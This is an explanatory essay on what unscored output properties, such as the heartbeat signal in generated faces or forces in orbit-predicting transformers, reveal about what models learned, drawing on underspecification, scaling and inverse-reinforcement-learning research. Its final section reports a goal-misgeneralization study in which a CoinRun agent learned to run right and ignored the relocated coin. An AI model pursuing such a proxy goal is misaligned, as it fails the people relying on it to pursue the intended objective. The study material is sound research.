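# Unsupervised properties of AI models as evidence of what training taught them

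## What an unsupervised property is, and the claim made for it

An unsupervised property of an AI model is a measurable feature of the model's output that no part of training directly rewards or penalises. One example is the pulse in a synthetic face. Companies train video generators to make clips that look right, but do not score the clips on whether the person on screen has a heartbeat. In real footage, each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin too slightly for people to see but enough for a camera to record. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) uses those changes to estimate a heart rate from ordinary video.

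Some researchers treat features like this as unusually good evidence about what a model has learned. Developers can push a model towards the right result on anything they score, so success there may show only that they did so. A feature that nobody scored might come out right only if the model had picked up something of how the real thing works. This raises the questions of what an error in such a feature shows about what the model learned, and whether larger models stop making it.

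### What training scores

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in small steps that raise or lower some quantity, called the training objective. If the objective measures error, so that lower is better, it is called the loss. A language model's loss usually measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Pretraining reduces this loss over a very large body of text and produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

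Microsoft AI pretrained its reasoning model *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens. In a technical report of the same name, the company writes that this stage and a shorter one after it give the base model broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". Microsoft AI also tests its design choices on a ladder of models of increasing scale, from 3.9 billion parameters to about a trillion, because an improvement that helps a small model often fades in a large one. Scale here means a model's size together with the amount of data and computation used to train it.

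Video generators go through similar stages with different scores. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator with 13.6 billion parameters. In pretraining, the developers take a real clip in compressed form, x₀, and mix it with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The network receives the mixture and has to predict x₀ − ε, the direction from the noise back to the clip. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true direction, averaged over many clips and noise levels. Post-training then adds rewards for visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matches its text prompt.

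None of these scores measures a pulse. But the squared error covers everything in the compressed clip, so if a real pulse survives the compression, a network that reproduces it gets a very slightly lower loss. The definition includes the word "directly" because a property can affect a score without having a score of its own.

"Unsupervised" also has an older and more common meaning, which is learning from data that people have not labelled. Meituan, for example, sorts its training videos into content types by clustering their captions, and calls the result "unsupervised categorization". Whether a property is unsupervised in the sense used here has nothing to do with labels. A base model learns from unlabelled text, but its next-token predictions are about as closely supervised, in this sense, as possible.

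### Four ways a property can escape direct scoring

A property is unconstrained if it can take any value without changing the loss. Clean examples are hard to find, but hue comes close under one of Meituan's rewards. The model that scores motion gave higher scores to certain colours, so the developers gave it only greyscale video. Clips that are identical in greyscale now get the same motion score, whatever their hues. But the reward for matching the prompt still uses colour, so a request for a red car constrains the car's hue.

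A weakly constrained property does affect the loss, but so little that the model learns it late or not at all. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025) gives a law for this in diffusion models, which turn noise into images or video. If the training data is split into independent directions of variation, and λ is the variance along one of them, the training time needed to get that direction right scales roughly as λ^(−α), where α is a positive constant. Global structure has high variance, so the model learns it early, while fine detail can take orders of magnitude longer. If α were 1, a flicker with a ten-thousandth of the variance of the overall lighting, which roughly describes a pulse, would take ten thousand times as long to learn as the lighting.

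Nobody trains directly for an implied property either, but it follows from minimising the loss. The best-studied candidate is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is correct only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would lower the loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should make such corrections, at least where the model can easily learn them, and so base models should be calibrated.

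An inherited property is one that the model copies from its input. Face-swapping software puts a new face on a real video, and the result can carry the pulse of the person in the original footage, as Harraq and Aldwairi note in *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026). That pulse is correct, but it is almost no evidence of what the software learned about hearts. Talking-face generators avoid this problem because they animate a single still photograph to match a soundtrack. As *PulseGuard* (2026) points out, there is no real video from which a pulse could come.

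So the same property can belong to different cases in different systems. The pulse is inherited in a face swap but at best weakly constrained in a clip generated from text. A claim that models get the pulse right or wrong is meaningless unless it specifies the kind of generator.

### Constraints outside the loss

A developer can also shape a property without writing it into a formula, most obviously through human judgement. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), the developers train their reward models on people's preferences between pairs of images, then have people compare finished videos as better, the same or worse. The raters consider, among other things, whether motion looks plausible, so a generator can lose a comparison because a walk looks wrong, even though nobody defined a correct walk. Ratings therefore put some pressure on much of what viewers notice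 in synthetic video, such as extra fingers or a cup that passes through a table, and it would be a mistake to call these properties unsupervised.

People who rate videos by eye cannot reward a model for the pulse, because they cannot see it. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (2025) lists "visually imperceptible change" as one of two key characteristics of physiological signals in video. The pulse is therefore a cleaner test case than hands or shadows, which raters can see.

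The choice of which model to release can also greatly affect what properties it has. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and they train many variants and keep those that do well on their tests. Microsoft AI counts evaluation suites and safety tests, alongside data and rewards, as parts of a single "empirical optimization loop". *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a research blog post, tests the open model OLMo3 32B at different points in pretraining to see whether it applies a pattern or merely copies. On this small test, the model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A developer who used the test to choose among these three checkpoints would release a model with the ability, even though the loss did not include the test. Outsiders seldom know the full list of tests behind a commercial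 model, so the claim that a released model's property was unsupervised is usually an informed guess.

### The claim in its strongest form

The argument from unsupervised properties to what a model learned has three steps:

1. Training leaves some properties of the output alone.
2. A model that had learned the real process behind its data would get those properties right anyway.
3. So errors in them show that the model learned something else, and scale will not remove them.

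The "real process" is whatever produces the data in the world. For a video of a face, that includes blood moving under skin and light reflecting off it. For an answer to a sum, it is the arithmetic. The argument is attractive because one process has many effects. A model that had captured the process would reproduce all of them, so the unscored effects would distinguish it from a model that had captured only the scored ones and would fail on the rest.

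Early work on detecting fake video used this reasoning. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) compared real footage to banknotes that carry a mark made by a process unknown to the forger. They wrote that physics and biology leave such a mark on authentic video, and that generators have yet to replicate it, however realistic their pictures look, because they "do not know" how it works. *Embers of autoregression* argues similarly that training language models to predict the next word of internet text puts particular pressures on them, and that researchers can use those pressures to predict where the models will succeed and fail. Neither paper's argument depends on all three steps of the claim. The word "yet" in *FakeCatcher* allows that later generators could learn the mark, and *Embers of autoregression* can predict where models fail without predicting that they will keep failing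 there.

The middle step is the most open to doubt, because a model can learn part of a process. A portrait painter who understands how light falls on a cheek, but has no idea how skin colour varies within a second, has still learned something real about faces. A missing pulse shows, at most, that the generator lacks the part of the process that makes pulses. Concluding that it learned only surface appearance requires further evidence, such as errors in many unrelated unscored properties of the same model.

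The forecast about scale depends on which of the four cases applies. If a property is truly unconstrained, every value of it gives the same loss, so more data or computation does not favor the right one. This is an instance of underspecification, in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well. If a property is weakly constrained, longer training on more data can pick up effects that were too small to matter before. An implied property should improve as the loss approaches its minimum. The pessimistic forecast is therefore strongest for unconstrained properties, but hue and the pulse both looked unconstrained at first and then turned out to have some effect on a score.

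### Other explanations of the same error

An error in an unsupervised property supports the claim only if duller explanations fail. There are at least four of these.

The training signal may have been small. According to the spectral-bias account, a generator that stops training early lacks fine detail because it has not trained long enough, though it is capable of learning it. If this is right, more training should reduce the error in a predictable order, starting with the larger effects.

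LongCat-Video's architecture may rule the property out. The model generates compressed tokens, each representing a block four frames long and sixteen pixels on a side, and a separate network expands them into video. A faint colour change could disappear in the compression, in which case the generator could not have learned it. A simple check is to compress a real video, expand it again without the generator, and see whether the pulse is still there.

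A third possibility is that the measurement is bad. Harraq and Aldwairi tested detectors that supposedly recognise fake faces by their missing heartbeat, and found that on fully synthesised video they work just as well on the background as on the face. The background has no pulse even in real video, so the detectors are separating real from fake by some other difference, and their accuracy is poor evidence about pulses.

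Or the model may have the ability but not always show it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models easy questions in families of four close variants, with repeated attempts at each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They got at least one right answer in sixteen attempts for every family, but got all sixteen right for only about 86% of families. So a single wrong answer from one of these models is weak evidence that it cannot do the task.

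Defenders of the claim can reply to that last point that consistency, giving the same answer to the same question across repeated tries and rewordings, can itself be an unsupervised property, and that a model that had really learned to count would count correctly every time. The reply has some force, but people who clearly can count also miscount, and how reliably a model uses an ability is a separate question from whether it has the ability.

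### Which properties get studied

People collect the properties that models get wrong. They notice when an image generator draws a hand with six fingers, but overlook the hundreds of unscored details it draws correctly in the same picture. A survey of known failures will therefore make unsupervised properties look far less reliable than they are, even if each failure is real.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes the problem for language tests. If a model makes any errors, someone can build a test from them on which it scores zero, whatever its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* also selects for errors, but less strictly. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that had spread on social media, wrote new questions of the same types, and kept only those that at least one model in a panel got wrong at least once. They also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure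 had to look absurd for such a capable system. Most of the models they later scored came out after they had finished collecting questions, which limits the distortion, but the questions are still not a random sample of easy questions.

The age of the models studied makes the bias worse. Bowman examined ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference and found a median gap of nearly three years between a model's release and its analysis. Later papers then cited old failures as if they applied to current systems. A list of failures drawn from models of different ages cannot show which failures persisted, and this is a serious fault in evidence for a claim about whether errors persist as models get larger. A fair test would set the list of properties before anyone looked at the outputs, include some that models should get right according to theory, and measure all of them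 again on each new generation of models.

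## Theory: what a training objective fixes and what it leaves open

A test that fixes its list of properties in advance also needs a prediction for each one. Each prediction depends on how tightly the training objective constrains the property and, where the objective leaves it open, on what else determines it.

### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Developers usually judge a model by its error on held-out data: examples from the same source as the training data that they set aside at random. Let F be all the models an architecture can express, R(f) the held-out error of a model f, R_min the lowest such error in F, and ε a difference too small to matter. The near-best models form the set

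F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Training is underspecified if it could return many members of F* that behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this definition.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic in which infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. To take illustrative numbers, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. In their simulation, the predicted peak depended on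 the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

Nobody can write out F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained copies of a model on the same data, in most cases changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. After checking that the copies scored almost the same on held-out data, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one aspect of behaviour.

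They looked for disagreement between copies because errors alone could come from misleading data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every copy of such a model should have the same fault, since the ink helps it predict the labels. If the copies have different faults, the data did not determine them.

| Model and task | Copies | Held-out result | Stress-test result |
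|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger model for the same task | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of its gender associations with US employment figures: 0.3 to 0.7 |
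| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times per task. One test measured whether a copy rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". Some copies' ratings closely followed the real share of women in each profession, while others' hardly did. A copy's accuracy was only weakly correlated with its gender associations (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a model could do the task well without strong gender associations.

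A model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records showed a similar pattern. Fifteen versions with different random seeds and network types scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on held-out patients. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests, the scores fell and varied more between versions. But in a preliminary trial, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out patients.

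The result is less clear for a model that classifies skin conditions. The researchers suspected that accuracy on some skin types varied between copies, but the variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one type (p = 0.03), and they call that analysis exploratory.

These experiments make a model's errors weaker evidence of what training taught it. An error in an unscored property may be an accident of one training run, and another copy trained on the same data and objective with a different random seed might get it right. Few people can afford to retrain a large commercial model fifty times, so most tests of such models cannot rule this out. But if every copy makes the same error, such as producing output that lacks a pulse, the seed is not the reason.

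*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes, vol(H′)/vol(H). H is the space of all models with a given architecture. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has low error on training and validation data, and any two models give different answers on nearly all inputs from outside the training distribution.

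Taken literally, the condition about different answers is too strict for their yes-or-no tasks. Of any three models, at least two must agree on each input, so H′ could never contain more than two. In practice they use a looser test, in which they train several models together, penalise them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input, and treat how many still fit the data as a sign of underspecification. On questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the picture.

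### How little a pulse adds to the loss

Most of these stress tests use inputs unlike the training data, so the training loss does not directly constrain how a model handles them. But ordinary footage contains the pulse, so omitting it raises the loss slightly. The objective leaves the pulse open in practice only if that increase is less than ε.

Suppose the pulse makes skin colour vary as a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.5 grey levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The mean square of a sine wave is half the square of its amplitude, so a video that omits the pulse has an extra mean squared error of 0.5²/2 = 0.125 on each face pixel. If the face fills a tenth of the frame, the average over the frame is 0.0125. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels adds 2² = 4, which is 320 times as much, and this error is unavoidable because no generator can predict the noise.

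Measured values give the pulse a somewhat larger share. *DistancePPG* (Kumar, Veeraraghavan and Sabharval, 2015) reports that, when brightness was averaged over a whole face, the pulse stayed within ±1 on the camera's scale, about the size of its rounding step. On a 255-level scale, an amplitude of 1 gives a variance of 1²/2 = 0.5 squared levels on the face and 0.05 over the frame. *Non-contact transmittance photoplethysmographic imaging (PPGI) for long-distance cardiovascular monitoring* (2015) reports noise with a standard deviation of 1.02 levels from a camera pointed at a dark field, which is a variance of 1.04. The pulse variance would then be about 5% of the noise variance.

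That is probably near the upper end. An amplitude of 1 is the most that Kumar and colleagues' figure allows, and a dark field excludes the noise that light itself adds. Darker skin gives a weaker signal because melanin absorbs more of the light. Some training clips may have hardly any usable pulse. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) notes that the pulse can be as small as the sensor noise in very dark footage, and that overexposure can remove it completely.

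Yet a pulse this small is easy to measure by averaging over many pixels. Koprowski (2016), in *Blood pulsation measurement using cameras operating in visible light*, used some of the cheapest webcams and measured heart rates to within two beats per minute in sunlight, provided the image had at least 40,000 pixels. If noise is independent between pixels, averaging 40,000 of them divides its standard deviation by 200, from 2 levels to 0.01, while the pulse remains because all the skin changes together. A squared-error loss adds up errors pixel by pixel and gives no extra weight to this shared pattern. So a detector can easily find that the pulse is missing even when its absence barely raises the generator's training loss.

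### Why small savings may come late

Training changes parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, so large savings tend to come before small ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a quantitative theory on a related idea. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", such as a fact or a method for adding numbers, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. If the pieces are ranked by how often they help with a prediction, the k-th piece helps on a share of examples

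p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Networks learn the most useful pieces first. If each piece saves the same amount of loss whenever it helps, a network with the first n pieces is left with an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. This would explain why loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when models get larger.

The theory also predicts how long a piece takes to learn. If the number of training steps needed is inversely proportional to how often the piece helps, a piece that helps a thousandth as often takes a thousand times as many steps. The network's size separately limits how many pieces it can learn. If each piece takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C pieces, and it never learns the rarer ones however long it trains.

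Michaud and colleagues first checked this on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, some common and some rare. For each puzzle, the model had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string added up to an odd number. The error on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, generally sooner for common puzzles. The total loss fell smoothly because it averaged over hundreds of these drops. In a system like this, an error that stays the same across several small models can still vanish in the next larger one.

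The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction, as a rough way to find the pieces. The group sizes declined with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the theory. The researchers put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many alternatives. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that the pieces are separate and all-or-nothing.

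*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with later work and finds that it predicts the effect of model size well, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n if the optimizer compensates for small gradients. For α = 0.4, the value in the puzzle experiment, a skill used a thousandth as often would take about 140 times as long to learn, instead of 1,000 times.

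Most well-lit faces show a pulse, so it is far more common than an obscure fact, but reproducing it reduces the training loss very little each time. Applying Michaud and colleagues' theory to video would therefore require ranking pieces by their frequency multiplied by that reduction. This seems reasonable and fits the spectral-bias law for diffusion models, but Michaud and colleagues tested the theory only on puzzles and text.

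### When compression removes the property

The calculation above also assumes that the pulse survives the compression that generators like Meituan's use. If the encoder, the network that compresses the video, produces exactly the same code for a clip with and without a pulse, the generator's loss is identical in both cases, so it doesn't constrain the pulse at any scale.

The decoder, which turns codes back into video, is unlikely to restore the pulse. If developers train it to minimise squared error, its best output for a code is the average of all the clips that share that code. The heartbeats in those clips fall at different moments, so averaging largely cancels them out. A decoder trained in another way could add a pulse, but the generator would not have produced it.

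Noise can help small signals survive lossy compression. Without noise, a pixel whose true brightness swings between 119.8 and 120.2 rounds to 120 in every frame. Noise makes the pixel round up slightly more often when the skin is brighter, so averaging over many pixels recovers the swing. This helps explain how Koprowski could read a pulse from webcams with only 256 brightness levels. An encoder that smooths away the noise before rounding could also lose the pulse. Developers also train new encoders to replace old ones, so a generation of models with a better encoder might produce a pulse even if the generator were no larger.

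### From behaviour back to the objective

The argument from unsupervised properties uses a model's behaviour to infer what training taught it. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure. Researchers observe an expert's behaviour and try to infer the reward function (the rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that the expert was maximising.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given expert's behaviour is optimal. These always include a reward of zero for every outcome, which is useless because it makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the candidates, they preferred rewards that made the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This preference is their own assumption, since the expert's behaviour is optimal under every candidate.

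A small example shows how much behaviour can establish:

- A robot that can fetch either coffee or tea always fetches coffee.
- Rewards for coffee and tea of (1, 0), (5, 2) and (0, 0) all fit; (0, 1) does not.

The observation eliminates every reward that puts tea above coffee. That is real information, but infinitely many rewards remain.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what stays uncertain about an agent's reward even with unlimited data. For an agent that usually but not always picks the better action, they found two kinds of change to the reward that leave its behaviour the same. One, potential shaping, assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor for later rewards. Along any endless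 path, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so the agent's choices don't change.

The other way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is to move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as 101 and −99, as long as the coin stays fair. If the coin always lands tails, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the probabilities of an action's results differ in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, not only on the action itself.

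Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for agents that keep some randomness in their choices, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

Developers of a video generator already know its loss and want to infer what the network learned from it, but the same logic applies. If a generated face has no pulse, that rules out the hypothesis that the system learned the whole process and reproduces all of it, but it doesn't establish which of the other hypotheses is correct. Thousands more clips of the same kind would not settle this, though examining retrained copies of the model or testing its encoder and decoder on real footage might.

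### What each case predicts as scale grows

If a face-swapping model copies the skin faithfully, the inherited pulse should be about right whatever the model's size. A larger model might preserve the pulse better, or might redraw more of the face and lose it.

When the loss does not constrain a property, the seed, architecture and optimizer determine its value. They may happen to produce the right one, so the theory does not predict that models will always get the property wrong. Unless the architecture forces a single value, retrained copies should keep disagreeing on it. D'Amour and colleagues' BiT results fit this prediction, since copies of the larger model still differed even though its average accuracy on the stress tests was much higher.

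Teney and colleagues argue that the knowledge missing from an underspecified task "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures". This is right if the extra data resembles the old. But a larger collection of photographs is likely to include some birds on city streets, and training on these penalises a model for recognising birds by their background. More data can therefore constrain a property that the smaller dataset left open.

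Implied properties such as calibration should improve with the loss only on the kinds of input that the loss covers. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared two models for detecting eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The models had nearly identical calibration on images from four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on images from a fifth type that neither had encountered.

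Weakly constrained properties should appear roughly in order of their effect on the loss, and they could take a very long time to appear. Across six of the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell with the number of parameters to the power −0.083. At that rate, halving the loss through size alone would take about 4,000 times as many parameters. Better training methods and more data also lower the loss, so parameter count is a poor predictor of when a pulse will appear. The mix of training data matters too. In the illustrative calculation, switching to close-ups in which the face fills the frame would make the pulse's contribution to the loss ten times as large, with no change in scale.

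## Experiments on small models whose true rules are known

Nobody can write down the whole process that produces ordinary video or internet text, so it is hard to say what a model trained on such data should have learned. Some researchers therefore train small models on data generated from a rule they chose. They can then calculate the correct value of any property, including ones that training never scored, and check whether the data contained enough information to determine it. They can also change one part of the set-up and train again.

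*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example of data that cannot determine the rule. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, can keep a planet moving in a circle, but a spring-like force that grows with distance can produce the same circle. By the paper's formulas, a planet released from rest at twice the circle's radius would fall halfway to the centre in 1.05 units of time under the spring-like force and in 2.57 under gravity. A model trained only on the circle could predict every position on it perfectly and still be wrong about the fall, because its training data fit both forces.

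### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

Real orbits are mostly ellipses, which contain more information. Johannes Kepler described their shape in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

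They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about a six-thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

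Training never scored forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small new dataset, to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

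They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different false law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, the researchers built an "oracle" that predicts the force from the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

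This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model did not apply Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it had five laws of its own. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and a search for a formula that fits inaccurate predictions could easily return a different odd formula each time. The control shows only that the search works when the predictions are accurate.

Using force as the test is also a problem because force is proportional to the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from the orbit. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from every test system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motions. The search still returned a false law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing information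 about mass does not fully explain the failure.

### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test. A few examples always fit many possible patterns, and a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those patterns over others. If a model has learned Newtonian mechanics, they argue, it should favour patterns that depend on the Newtonian state: the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Their inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

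1. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Within a dataset, every label is the same simple function of the state, and each dataset uses a different function.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of inputs, calculate how close the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Repeat this with an oracle that receives the state directly, and compare the results.

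For the orbits, the measure in step 4 is

I(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

where m_D(x) is the prediction for input x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. Two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar predictions from every copy, whatever function it learned. The orbit model did badly. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

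Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to models trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. The first score measures how consistently a model gives the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same board, and the second measures how consistently it gives different predictions for different boards. Both run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84.

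Pretraining taught the model something useful about the board, although these two scores alone suggest it taught nothing. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to say which colour had more pieces, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. Vafa and colleagues did find that models with better scores tend to do better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they compared only a few models.

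They also give a plausible account of what the Othello models learned. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but its incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had scored the model on its next move, and the model had recovered about as much of the board as it needed for that. The middle step of the argument from unsupervised properties overlooks this kind of partial learning.

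### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit model's failure in its design. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random internal code, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained model Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear formula for reading a bin's coordinate from its code had an R² of only 0.86. A model with coordinates encoded this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, and so to calculate gravity.

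A bigger model would probably not have fixed this. On a simpler task with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Lengthening the internal codes beyond about eight numbers hardly helped.

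Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with ordinary decimal numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from small errors. With the best settings for each, this version predicted orbits better than the token version at every data size, but it still did not arrive at Newton's law until they limited how much of the past it received.

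For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion approximately satisfies

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. A model that receives only the last two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one. A model that receives a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues tested for both methods with linear probes, which are linear formulas that try to read a quantity from a model's internal activity:

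| Past positions the model receives | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With the same data and objective, context length largely determined whether the model represented orbits in Newton's way or in Kepler's. The long-context model, which used Kepler's, had still learned something true, since planets do move in ellipses. It also predicted their positions more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. The training objective therefore favoured Kepler's method. If that is also true of larger models, reducing the loss further would not lead them to Newton's law.

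Rounding probably had a similar effect in Vafa and colleagues' experiment. For a planet orbiting a sun-like star at Earth's distance from the sun, a·Δt² over one week is about the width of one of their bins. At ten times that distance it is a hundredth of a bin, and about three quarters of their simulated planets orbit even farther out. Two or three weekly positions therefore give almost no information about the force on most planets, and an accurate model has to use a long stretch of the orbit.

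Liu and colleagues gave their model an easier problem, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varies tenfold and two positions are not enough to work out that mass, so a two-step model would fail there. Liu and colleagues also chose two steps because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. A linear probe shows that a model contains information about forces, but not that the model would use that information in a new task, which the inductive bias probe was meant to test.

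*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) also found that the form of the input mattered. The agents in the study controlled simple simulated objects, such as a pendulum, using a network that predicts the results of their actions. Agents given exact positions and velocities had better predictions than agents given camera images, but the image-based agents could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one type of agent, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the predictions alone. The image-based versions then did much worse on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of the physics.

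### Goals that training could not separate

Elliptical orbits contain evidence for Newton's law, but in an older experiment the training data gave an agent no way to tell two goals apart. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and still played competently to the end of the level.

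Such an agent can still look fairly successful. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it. It mostly got the coin by running into it by chance along its route.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values near the wall, and a coin didn't discernibly change them. Two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single description of what the model learned fits both.

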